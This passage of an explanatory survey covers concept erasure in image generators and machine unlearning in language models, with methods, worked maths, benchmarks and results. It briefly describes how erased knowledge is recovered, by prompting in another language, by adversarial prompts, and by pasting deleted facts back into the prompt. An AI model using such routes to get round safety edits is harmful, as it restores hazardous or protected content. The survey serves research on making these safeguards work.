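where r stands for prompts to retain and λ for how much they count. ESD uses the prediction derived above as its target and omits the second term, and ablation uses the anchor's prediction. In AEGIS an algorithm searches for the target. Li and colleagues found that erasing "nudity" with ESD hardly changed the model's predictions for "sexual" or "erotic", so they look for an embedding near the centre of the whole group of related words and steer away from that.

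When an anchor is far from the target, the weights have to change a lot to connect them. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes moving the concept only as far as necessary. The method trains W_k and W_v, and it measures the similarity of two outputs by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. One term in the training error changes the concept's output until it is sufficiently unlike the original. A second term requires the new output to keep a set fraction of the concept's original similarity to the anchor. If that fraction is 80%, "nurse", which starts with a similarity of 0.9 to "professional", must stay above 0.72, while "street performer", which starts at 0.4, need only stay above 0.32. Once both conditions hold, these terms stop changing the weights. On Stable Diffusion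 1.4, the method balanced erasing and preserving better than seven earlier methods for celebrities, styles, and commercial characters and products. For nudity, it roughly equalled the best of them.

### Solving for the new weights

The third approach needs no training loop. In Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, the developer lists a set E of concepts to erase and a set P to preserve, then calculates new matrices in place of W_k and W_v. For each matrix, the best W minimises

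Σ over c in E of ‖W c − v*‖² + Σ over p in P of ‖W p − W_old p‖²

The first sum is small when every erased concept gives its new output v*. For an artist's name, v* can be the old output for the word "art", and for nudity it is the old output for an empty prompt. The second sum is small when the preserved concepts give the same outputs as before. The expression is quadratic in W, so setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation, whose solution is

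W = (Σ v* cᵀ + Σ W_old p pᵀ) (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

Here c cᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in c times the j-th.

A small example can be done by hand. Let embeddings have only two numbers, and let W_old be the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged. The concept to erase is (1, 0), with the simplest possible new output, (0, 0). The concept to preserve is (0.6, 0.8). Because v* is zero, the first bracket contains only p pᵀ:

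- The first bracket has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).
- The second bracket has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).
- The inverse of the second bracket has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125).
- The product W has rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1).

This W sends (1, 0) to (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) to itself, so it meets both requirements exactly. But it also moves an unlisted neighbour, (0.8, 0.6), to (0.45, 0.6), which is 0.75 times (0.6, 0.8). The neighbour loses a quarter of its length and now points in the same direction as the preserved concept, because erasing one of only two dimensions leaves every output on a single line.

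Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room, but the second bracket has an inverse only if the listed concepts together span all those dimensions. Gandikota and colleagues guarantee this by also preserving each coordinate axis, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the second bracket and the same multiple of W_old to the first. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE with repeated edits that leave many entries of the matrix at zero, keeps such a term for the same reason. The added term makes the erasure incomplete. With a multiple of 0.1 in the worked example, (1, 0) moves to about (0.13, 0), so about 13% of the concept's output survives.

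The calculation takes less than a minute. In the test with ten kinds of object, UCE reduced recognition of the erased object from 78.2% to 2.6%, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u, and recognition of the others did not fall. UCE can also erase many concepts at once, but erasing too many degrades the images. After it erased 100 artists, the FID was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49, but after 500 it was 72.40. The CLIP score, which uses a separate network to measure how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 31.32 for the original model to 30.08 after 100 artists and 21.06 after 500. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists two successors that go further: MACE, which removes up to 100 concepts precisely by adding small trained adapters, and EMCID, which can make over 1,000 edits at once.

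### Rotating the weights

UCE can change the matrix in any way that reduces its two sums. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that this freedom is the problem. They altered the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three ways and asked for a cat. When they halved every weight, the model still drew a cat. Rotating all the columns together by a small amount changed the subject of the picture, and rotating each column separately ruined its quality. They conclude that the direction of a column carries the meaning, while the angles between columns keep the pictures coherent. One test with cats is weak evidence for a general principle, but the method they based on that principle did well on much larger tests.

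Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) changes a matrix only by rotating it, so W_new = Q W_old, where QᵀQ = I (a condition that also allows reflections). This preserves the lengths of the outputs and the angles between them. In the simplest version, Q should turn each erased concept's output towards its anchor's and leave the retained outputs where they are. This is a classical problem with an exact solution. If the columns of A are the current outputs and the columns of B are the desired ones, then Q = U Vᵀ, where U Σ Vᵀ is the singular value decomposition of B Aᵀ.

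A rotation can't shrink a vector, so OCE can only turn a concept into something else. It could not send (1, 0) to zero, as the worked example requires. When there are many concepts to erase, the separate instructions also begin to conflict, so in this case Sun and colleagues treat the concepts as a group. They steer the whole space spanned by the group away from directions the anchors don't use, instead of pairing each concept with its anchor.

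In their hardest test, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. They then used celebrity-recognition software to check new pictures for those celebrities and for 100 others.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Time to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.2% | 97.5% | – |
| ESD | 18.8% | 24.2% | 30 minutes |
| Concept ablation | 0.8% | 11.1% | 90 minutes |
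| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 2.1 seconds |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 30 minutes |
| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 4.3 seconds |

The second and third columns matter together. Ablation left the fewest erased celebrities recognisable, but it also made almost everyone else unrecognisable. OCE left slightly more of the erased celebrities recognisable but preserved nearly everyone else, and it took only seconds. It was much better than ESD and UCE at both removing the chosen celebrities and keeping the others, and better than MACE by a smaller margin.

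### Projecting the concept out

Another recent approach removes a direction from the values instead of retraining or re-solving the weights. If e is a unit vector along the target's value, multiplying any value by I − e eᵀ removes its component along e. In the worked example, this deletes the target's value (1, 0) completely but damages the preserved concept, changing it from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8).

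*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) presents PARSE, a method that first subtracts from e everything it shares with the concepts to retain. In the example, (1, 0) without its part along (0.6, 0.8) has the direction (0.8, −0.6). Projecting that direction out leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. However, (1, 0) becomes (0.36, 0.48), which still has 60% of its old length but now points along the preserved concept. UCE satisfied both demands in the same example because its matrix can stretch and skew, which a projection of this kind can't.

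PARSE also uses the diffusion model to choose what to erase and retain. It computes the contribution n(x, c) − n(x) of every token c in the vocabulary and ranks the tokens by how similar their contributions are to the target's. It then checks pictures generated from the top candidates and drops words such as "fruit" when the target is "apple", since most pictures of fruit contain no apple. Next, it searches for artificial embeddings that bring the concept back and removes their directions too if they are strong enough and don't overlap with retained directions.

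In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, direct prompts for nudity succeeded 2.1% of the time after the edit, down from 65.2%. The rate fell from 76.0% to zero for Van Gogh's style and from 96.2% to zero for garbage trucks. FID rose only slightly, from 14.23 to between 14.24 and 14.42. Saha and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't train the model's weights, but indexing the vocabulary still takes about five hours on eight high-end processors. This is done once per model, and each erasure then takes about eleven minutes on one of those processors.

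Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when they test the same method on the same model. Saha and colleagues found that concept ablation removed garbage trucks completely, but when Sun and colleagues tried it on five other everyday categories, such as aeroplanes and cats, recognition fell only from 98.1% to 97.7%. ESD-u removed 83% of nudity in its original paper but 64% in the UCE paper, which shares three authors with it. FID scores are also hard to compare because some researchers measure the edited model's pictures against real photographs and others against the original model's pictures. A difference between two methods is most informative when the same team tested both.

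### Newer image generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts noise with a U-Net, a type of network that has separate cross-attention layers. Newer diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use transformers, which lack these separate layers for UCE or OCE to edit. Infinity, another recent family, is autoregressive. It builds a picture in stages from coarse to fine and doesn't predict noise, so the ESD target has no direct equivalent.

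Some methods can be adapted to the image generator FLUX. Sun and colleagues applied their rotation to its embedding layers and erased Mickey Mouse while keeping Pikachu and Snoopy. Chatthee and colleagues also applied their method to FLUX.

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) present BLOCK, a method designed specifically for the newer models. In all of these models, the text passes through a narrow layer between the text encoder and the main network. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to give the same outputs using a much wider set of features, only 32 of which are active for any token. To erase Van Gogh, BLOCK finds the features that are active for the tokens of his name and rewrites their outgoing weights so that they reproduce the output for an empty token. Training the transcoder takes between 10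 and 100 minutes, once per model, and each erasure then takes about a second. The new layer is part of the model, so a user can't simply detach it, although anyone who has the original weights can put the old layer back.

Testing newer models also required a new way to detect styles. The standard benchmark's style classifier was trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it recognised only 2% to 6% of the styles in pictures the newer models made before any style was erased. Its failure to recognise a style therefore couldn't show that erasure had worked. Kumar and colleagues replaced it with LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA confirmed the style in 84 of the 89 pictures where two human raters had both seen it.

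They report the share of pictures in which LLaVA did not find the erased concept. The table instead shows the share in which it still did, and adds the rate before any edit.

| Model | Style: before | After UCE | After BLOCK | Object: before | After UCE | After BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% | 38.2% | 30.4% | 94.3% | 15.6% | 32.0% |
| FLUX | 31.8% | 32.6% | 11.4% | 95.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
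| Infinity-2B | 38.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% | 95.6% | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2% | 23.3% | 14.6% | 96.4% | 24.7% | 9.8% |

A removal score depends heavily on how often the model produced the concept before the edit. UCE scored 67.4% for removing styles from FLUX, but FLUX seldom produced these styles recognisably before the edit, and the edit made no real difference. BLOCK removed more than UCE in every case except objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it left twice as many as UCE did.

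The two methods were closer at removing nudity from FLUX. The detector's count fell from 605 to 173 with UCE and to 153 with BLOCK. They differed more in image quality, where FID rose from 21.32 to 30.71 with UCE but only to 22.78 with BLOCK.

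## How is a book, a person or a field of knowledge removed from a language model?

In an image generator, the prompt enters through a few matrices that engineers can edit separately. A language model has no separate matrices for the prompt, because the prompt and answer form one continuous text that passes through every layer. Most researchers therefore train the model further, and their methods differ mainly in what they train it to do.

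### Gradient ascent

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, and in the process the model learns grammar, the plots of novels, the lives of celebrities and virology.

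The simplest way to undo this is gradient ascent, which runs the same training on the forget set with the sign reversed, so that the loss goes up. Write p(y | x) for the probability of the answer or continuation y after the text x. The quantity to minimise is then

L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y | x)

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model briefly became more like one that had never been trained on the forgotten authors. Then its general ability dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish, an outcome they call "catastrophic collapse".

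The collapse happens because gradient ascent pushes weakly on what the model has learned best and at nearly full strength on what it has already lost. The derivative of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. The push on that logit is therefore only 0.01 when the probability is 99%, but 0.99 when it has fallen to 1%. The process also has no natural end point, since log p has no lower limit. An engineer can stop early, but the right moment is hard to find. When Zhang and colleagues removed 1% of the authors, the best result came at the sixth step, and they saw no pattern that would predict the best step in other cases. Adding a retain term, which is the ordinary training loss on text the model should keep, helped but did not prevent the collapse.

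### The Harry Potter experiment

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) found another problem with gradient ascent. Most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", penalising that word teaches the model to misunderstand "my name is". When the next word does depend on the book, making it less likely may only make another word from the same book more likely. For example, a model that becomes less likely to name Ron as Harry's best friend might name Hermione instead.

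Eldan and Russinovich wanted something to put in Ron's place. For every token in the books, they tried to estimate what a model that had never read them would have predicted, which they call the generic prediction. They worked on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, in these steps:

1. They trained a copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced" copy drifts towards Harry Potter with hardly any prompting, and continues "The scar on his" with "forehead".
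2. They had GPT-4 go through passages, list the expressions peculiar to the books and suggest an ordinary replacement for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch".
3. They swapped in the replacements and ran the original model on the altered text to get its logits for each next token.
4. They lowered the logit of every token that the reinforced copy rated higher, using the formula generic = original − α × max(0, reinforced − original), with α = 5. The token with the highest result became the new label.
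5. They trained the original model on the unaltered text of the books, with the new labels as the right answers.

Suppose the text reads "Harry Potter studies" and the surrounding page is full of spells, so in step 3 the model still gives "magic" a logit of 6 and "law" a logit of 5. If the reinforced copy gives them 7 and 5, the logit for "magic" drops to 6 − 5 × (7 − 6) = 1, the logit for "law" stays at 5, and "law" becomes the label.

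Swapping names caused a new problem, because it would train the model to complete "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is" with "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich therefore left a replaced name out of the loss after its first appearance in a block of text, and lowered the scores of replacements that had already appeared.

The unlearning took an hour or two of processor time, compared with 184,000 hours to train the original model. The researchers gave the new model 300 prompts based on passages from the books and had GPT-4 grade the completions for familiarity with them. Names and details unique to the books counted five times as much as general themes of wizardry. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero. The new model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and said his best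 friends were a talking cat and a dragon. On seven standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the largest loss was 2.6 percentage points.

Both sources of generic predictions mattered. With the reinforced copy alone, the model still failed basic prompts about Harry's friends. The dictionary alone could bring the model to the same familiarity score, but the model then did worse on most of the standard tests.

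The model kept some knowledge of Harry Potter. It still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and could supply the wizarding insult "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich thought their own prompts might miss more, so they published the model and invited others to attack it. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking in Russian brought back facts about Harry, Dumbledore and Snape. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), a reply to the experiment, is subtitled "Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported". The evidence supports the claim that the model stopped continuing English prompts the way the books do, which is narrower than the erasure Eldan and Russinovich announced.

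Rowling's books were also a convenient target because GPT-4 could already answer questions about them and they are full of invented words, which are easy to find and replace. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that the technique would carry over easily to non-fiction, which has fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues kept the simplicity of gradient ascent and repaired its push. They started from preference training, a common way of shaping chatbots, in which the developer supplies pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the better one. In unlearning there is only a bad answer, the one in the forget set. Dropping the good answer from the usual formula leaves negative preference optimisation (NPO):

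L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)

Here p is the probability the current model gives to the unwanted answer, p_ref is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive number the developer chooses. As p approaches zero, the logarithm approaches log 1, which is zero, so the loss has a lower bound.

The gradient shows why this is more stable. It equals the gradient of L_GA multiplied by a weight for each example:

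w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

At the start, p equals p_ref and the weight is 1, so NPO begins like gradient ascent. With β = 1, once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, the weight is about 0.02 and the example has almost stopped affecting the model. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.77 after the same drop. As β shrinks towards zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

For a simple classifier (logistic regression), Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them far more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The proof does not cover networks the size of a language model, where the evidence for NPO is experimental.

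TOFU suits such experiments because its 200 authors are fictitious. Researchers can apply the retraining standard directly by training one model on all 200 and another on only those to be kept. The benchmark compares the unlearned model with the retrained one using a statistical test, and counts a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's ability. After researchers reweighted the NPO and retain terms, it passed even when forgetting 90%.

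Models treated with gradient ascent tended to repeat words or write nonsense, and models trained to reply "I don't know" began to give that reply to common-sense questions. NPO with a retain term produced fluent answers in the right form but with wrong facts, which is closer to how a model never trained on the author would respond. Still, a p-value above 0.05 shows only that the test found no clear difference between two models. TOFU's fictional authors were also added to the model through brief extra training on a few thousand questions, while a real celebrity appears in the training data from the beginning and in many forms.

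### Steering the activations

Gradient ascent, the Harry Potter method and NPO all work on the probabilities of output tokens. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works further inside the model, on its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a model to lose a whole field of hazardous knowledge given only a sample of texts about it. RMU has two terms, which Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write in this form:

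L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average over hazardous texts of Σ_t ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over harmless texts of Σ_t ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

The sums run over the tokens t in a text. h_new(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h_old(t) is the activation at the same layer in a frozen copy of the original. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, fixed before training begins, and c sets the length of the target vector c·u. The first term trains the layer to give the same meaningless output for every token of a hazardous text, so the later layers receive little information about the text. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a fixed target, and the first term is zero once the activations reach it.

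A variant called CUT, described in one version of the WMDP paper, gets the direction from two contrasting prompts. It takes the model's activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism", subtracts those for "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and pushes the activations for hazardous text in the resulting direction. It computes the loss at one layer and changes only that layer and the two before it, which saves enough memory to use the method on a model with 34 billion parameters.

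A model that had never encountered a subject in training would process a question about it as an ordinary question, so a random direction is an odd target for unlearning. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, instead aim for the activations that the model produces for names it has never seen. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond mainly to familiar names and others mainly to made-up ones such as "Jaime Vasquez". To remove Stephen King, they train the model until his name deactivates the first group and activates the second. The loss is zero once every feature has passed a set threshold, so training can stop before it ruins the model. They also found that output-based methods left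 the target's internal activations largely intact, which suggests that a model can stop giving an answer while still processing the name as a familiar one.

### The WMDP benchmark

To test whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge, researchers need questions about it, but publishing the most dangerous questions would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team also withheld 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive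 to release. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the proxy works.

The unlearning method trains on separate texts rather than on the questions. Its forget set combines biology papers with documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, and its retain set is text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the safety gain would outweigh the loss of general ability.

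*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) compares several methods on Zephyr-7B, the open-weight chat model usually used for such tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, measures general knowledge. LLMU is based on gradient ascent, and SRMU is a refinement of RMU that the paper introduces.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
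|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
| After LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% |
| After RMU | 28.8% | 28.0% | 56.9% |
| After SRMU | 28.5% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

RMU lowered scores on both hazardous subjects almost to the level of random guessing. Its average general-knowledge score fell by 1.6 points, with larger losses in related harmless subjects such as virology. LLMU lost nearly 14 points of general knowledge and removed little of the hazardous knowledge. Later methods have improved slightly on RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B.

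Retraining such a model without the hazardous texts is too expensive, so nobody knows what the retrained model would score. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses 25% as a stand-in and notes that the true score would probably be at least that high. Someone who knows ordinary biology well can rule out some wrong options without any training in weapons, and the same should be true of a model. A model that scores exactly 25% may therefore have lost more than the retraining standard requires.

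A WMDP score near 25% also does not show that anything has been removed from the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that alters Zephyr-7B's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. The method cut the model's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than one point. Switching off the redirection would restore the original model. Because WMDP measures only a model's answers, finding out what knowledge remains in the model requires other evidence, such as relearning tests.

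RMU's success also depends on the model and the tuning. Atil and colleagues tested it on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a score that multiplies forgetting by retained ability. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr, but left the scores of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3 almost unchanged. The team's own variant of RMU, which compares only the directions of activations and adjusts α during training, did better on three of the models but scored zero on Llama. Yet *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that two Llama models treated with RMU, one of them Llama 3.1, answered only 33% and 37% of its biosecurity questions correctly, and 26% and 28% of its cybersecurity questions. Because the two teams got such different results from RMU on Llama 3.1, a developer can't assume that the published Zephyr figures will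 hold for another model.

### Building a forget set from the model's own knowledge

Eldan and Russinovich had the novels they wanted the model to forget, and Li and colleagues could collect papers on a field. Someone who wants a person removed usually has no comparable text and can't see which facts the model has learned. Several recent methods therefore take the forget set from the model itself, since it is the only record available.

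In the concept-unlearning method of Yamashita and colleagues, the model writes subject–relation–object triplets about the target. The original model then checks each triplet, and the method discards those it rejects. Each remaining triplet becomes a sentence in two parts, such as "Harry Potter" and "defeated Voldemort". The method applies gradient ascent or NPO only to the second part, which weakens the link between the two parts and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. It alternates this with training against ordinary descriptions of the target, which the original model wrote when asked "Tell me about Harry Potter".

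They tested this on 30 real people, one at a time, using only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Gradient ascent on the Wikipedia articles about these people made Mistral-7B forget them completely, but the model could then name other people from a description only 9% of the time and give facts about them only 12% of the time. With gradient ascent on the model's own triplets and descriptions, it forgot the targets just as completely but could still name other people 70% of the time and give facts about them 84% of the time. The team picked the best stopping point for each person, so an operator without test questions might do worse.

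The triplets covered only 38% of the facts about the target that Mistral had learned. Prompting for specific relations, such as place of birth or occupation, raised this to 88% and preserved more of the model's knowledge about other people. The model seems to have forgotten everything about the target even at 38% coverage because of the descriptions. Without them, it still gave the target's name in 80% of tests. Using only the descriptions made the model forget the target completely, but it also lost most of what it had learned about other people.

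Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, give a further reason for not asking users for a forget set. A user who uploads private facts to have them removed exposes them a second time, and a malicious user could submit someone else's facts or text designed to damage the model. A name is easier to check. Their method, MAGE, starts from a name or a one-line description and builds what they call a memory graph:

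1. It asks the model about the target many times and extracts the people, works and events that come up. Items that recur across the answers stay, and one-off mentions go, since they are more likely to be invented.
2. It asks again about each surviving item in connection with the target, and so works outwards. Links between items get more weight the more often they appear together.
3. It takes random walks through the graph that favour strong links, and turns each pair of neighbouring items into a question whose answer is the target. For Taylor Swift, one such question asks which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014.
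4. It makes a second set of questions with other answers, such as Ed Sheeran, to mark what the model should keep.

Any standard unlearning method can then use the two sets. On RWKU, a benchmark of 200 famous people, the original model scored 0.68 on questions about the targets. NPO lowered this to 0.33 with MAGE's questions, but only to 0.64 with the benchmark's own forget set. With MAGE's questions, however, the score on closely related people and topics also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40, and the score on TriviaQA, a general quiz, fell from 0.41 to 0.17. Much of MAGE's advantage over the benchmark's forget set may therefore come from the model getting worse at recalling facts of any kind. Gradient ascent with MAGE's questions removed less knowledge of the targets, leaving a score of 0.54, but it also did less damage to related knowledge, which scored 0.64.

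### When the request and the model don't match

A forget set can wrongly leave out facts that the model has learned or include facts that it hasn't. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues tested both errors under controlled conditions in September 2026. They taught a Llama 2 model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors from TOFU. One unlearning request covered five of those ten facts, and the other covered the same five plus five that the model had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer before unlearning and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

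| Facts | Before | Request for learned facts only | Request that adds unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 99.5% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| Learned but left out | 99.6% | 62.4% | 38.2% |
| About other authors | 99.5% | 65.8% | 41.2% |

When the model was made to forget half of what it had learned about a person, the probability of the omitted facts fell only about as much as that of facts about unrelated authors. This suggests that listing a few facts is not enough to remove a person. Adding unseen facts hardly improved the forgetting of the requested ones, and the probability of facts about other authors fell by a further 25 points.

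Kim and colleagues explain this through gradients. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set changes the loss on any other set by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of the two sets' gradients. When the model had learned the facts about an author, their gradient pointed mostly in directions specific to that author and overlapped little with the gradients for other authors. Unseen facts left nothing specific to undo, so their gradient overlapped broadly with the gradients for everything else.

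Their remedy, CONFS, prompts the model five times for what it has learned about a person, and GPT-4o breaks the answers into triplets. CONFS then uses follow-up questions to fill in missing details, such as when a book the model has named came out. It puts each resulting question to the model five more times and drops facts on which the answers contradict each other.

Even so, 54% of the facts that CONFS collected on TOFU were not among those the model had been taught. The figure was 68% for a forget set built in the style of the RWKU benchmark, and 91% when a language model simply recalled what it could. The damage increased in the same order, with the loss on other authors rising by 0.11, 0.31 and 3.53. Kim and colleagues count a fact as memorised if the model states it consistently, whether or not it is true or came from the training data. That definition is sensible for someone who wants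 a chatbot to stop repeating a false story about them, but it can't establish where the story came from.

Like the triplet method, CONFS handles only facts about named people and things. A laboratory technique is hard to split into subject, relation and object, so a developer who wants to remove a hazardous field still has to decide which documents represent it.

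## Where does a concept end, and what else is lost with it?

Every unlearning method starts from a target that someone has chosen, such as a name, a set of documents or a list of facts. A target is under-inclusive if the concept survives in material it leaves out, and over-inclusive if it includes material that people wanted to keep. Many targets are both, and a better algorithm can't correct them.

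### Three requests

In the Spider-Man example from Bogen and colleagues, deleting only the official images removes too little, because a model can still learn the character from images of costumes, toys and birthday cakes. Deleting everything related to Spider-Man removes too much, and would make the model useless for most other purposes. Even with a less sweeping deletion, the model would lose other superheroes in similar colours.

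Searching the training data more carefully wouldn't solve this, because one photograph can show both what the model should forget and what it should keep. A picture of a boy dressed as Spider-Man shows the character's suit and what a street looks like at Halloween. An output filter needs a boundary too. It has to recognise Spider-Man to block him, so a company that removed him from its generator would probably still run a filter that had learned what he looks like.

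Copyright adds a boundary that isn't visible in the picture, because fair use depends on what someone does with it. If one person sells mugs printed with an image of Spider-Man asleep at an office desk, and another prints the same image in an essay mocking superhero films, a court might find only the second use fair. A method that examines only the image has to treat both uses alike. Unlearning happens even earlier, before anyone has decided what to do with the picture. Bogen and colleagues note that generators usually have no information about the intended use, and that judges, who do, still struggle to decide which uses are fair.

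The concept "how to make a toxic molecule" has no official images to help define it. If developers delete only explicit recipes, the model keeps the school chemistry behind them and may still work out part of the answer. Deleting that chemistry too would leave the model unable to help a student or a water engineer. Yoon and colleagues raise the same problem with bomb-making, asking whether a system should block only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Users can also paste a deleted fact into the prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been deleted. Researchers call this "ununlearning".

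"Forget Stephen King" could mean removing facts about his life, his books, or discussion of his books, and each would affect other knowledge differently. Removing facts about his life would mostly spare the novels but would affect his memoir. Removing his books requires deciding whether the model may still summarise *The Shining* or name its author. Removing discussion of the books would also remove a fair amount of film history. Facts also imply other facts. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France might still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Even if the facts are arranged in a graph, developers must still decide how many links to follow from the fact being removed.

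Yoon and colleagues consider all of these policy choices. Researchers who build unlearning methods reply that an algorithm can learn a boundary from examples on both sides of it. That claim can be tested by comparing the results with what happens when nobody marks the boundary.

### What image generators lose

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods and then prompted it for related ones. When they erased "cat", they tested synonyms such as "kitten" and "tabby", which should also be erased, and lookalikes such as tigers and cheetahs, which should remain. They wrote more than ten prompts per concept and made ten pictures from each. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, recognised the concept, averaged over 10 erased objects and 15 erased artists.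 The methods Receler and AdvUnlearn train against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
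| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

UCE hardly affected similar objects, but it erased far too little. A user who wanted a cat could often get one by asking for a tabby. Receler closed most of that gap but lost about 20 points on similar objects. The loss was greater for artists, with CLIP recognising similar painters in about a third as many pictures after Receler as before. The trade-off isn't universal. For things that people name together but that look different, such as the sun and the moon, UCE cut recognition of the erased concept's synonyms to 31.4%, while recognition of the partner fell only from 88.5% to 86.1%.

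Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six methods with 5,056 prompts that combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car". Before erasure, the model produced the concepts it was supposed to keep about 92% of the time. Afterwards it did so between 53% and 68% of the time, depending on the method and the recognition software used, and the losses were worst for concepts close to the target. In one example, none of the edited models could produce a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased. UCE's original test had found no loss on other objects, but it used ten classes with little in common, such as French horns and churches. Such a test could miss damage to similar concepts, as in the worked matrix example for UCE, where the edit preserved the concept on its list but shrank an unlisted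 neighbour by a quarter.

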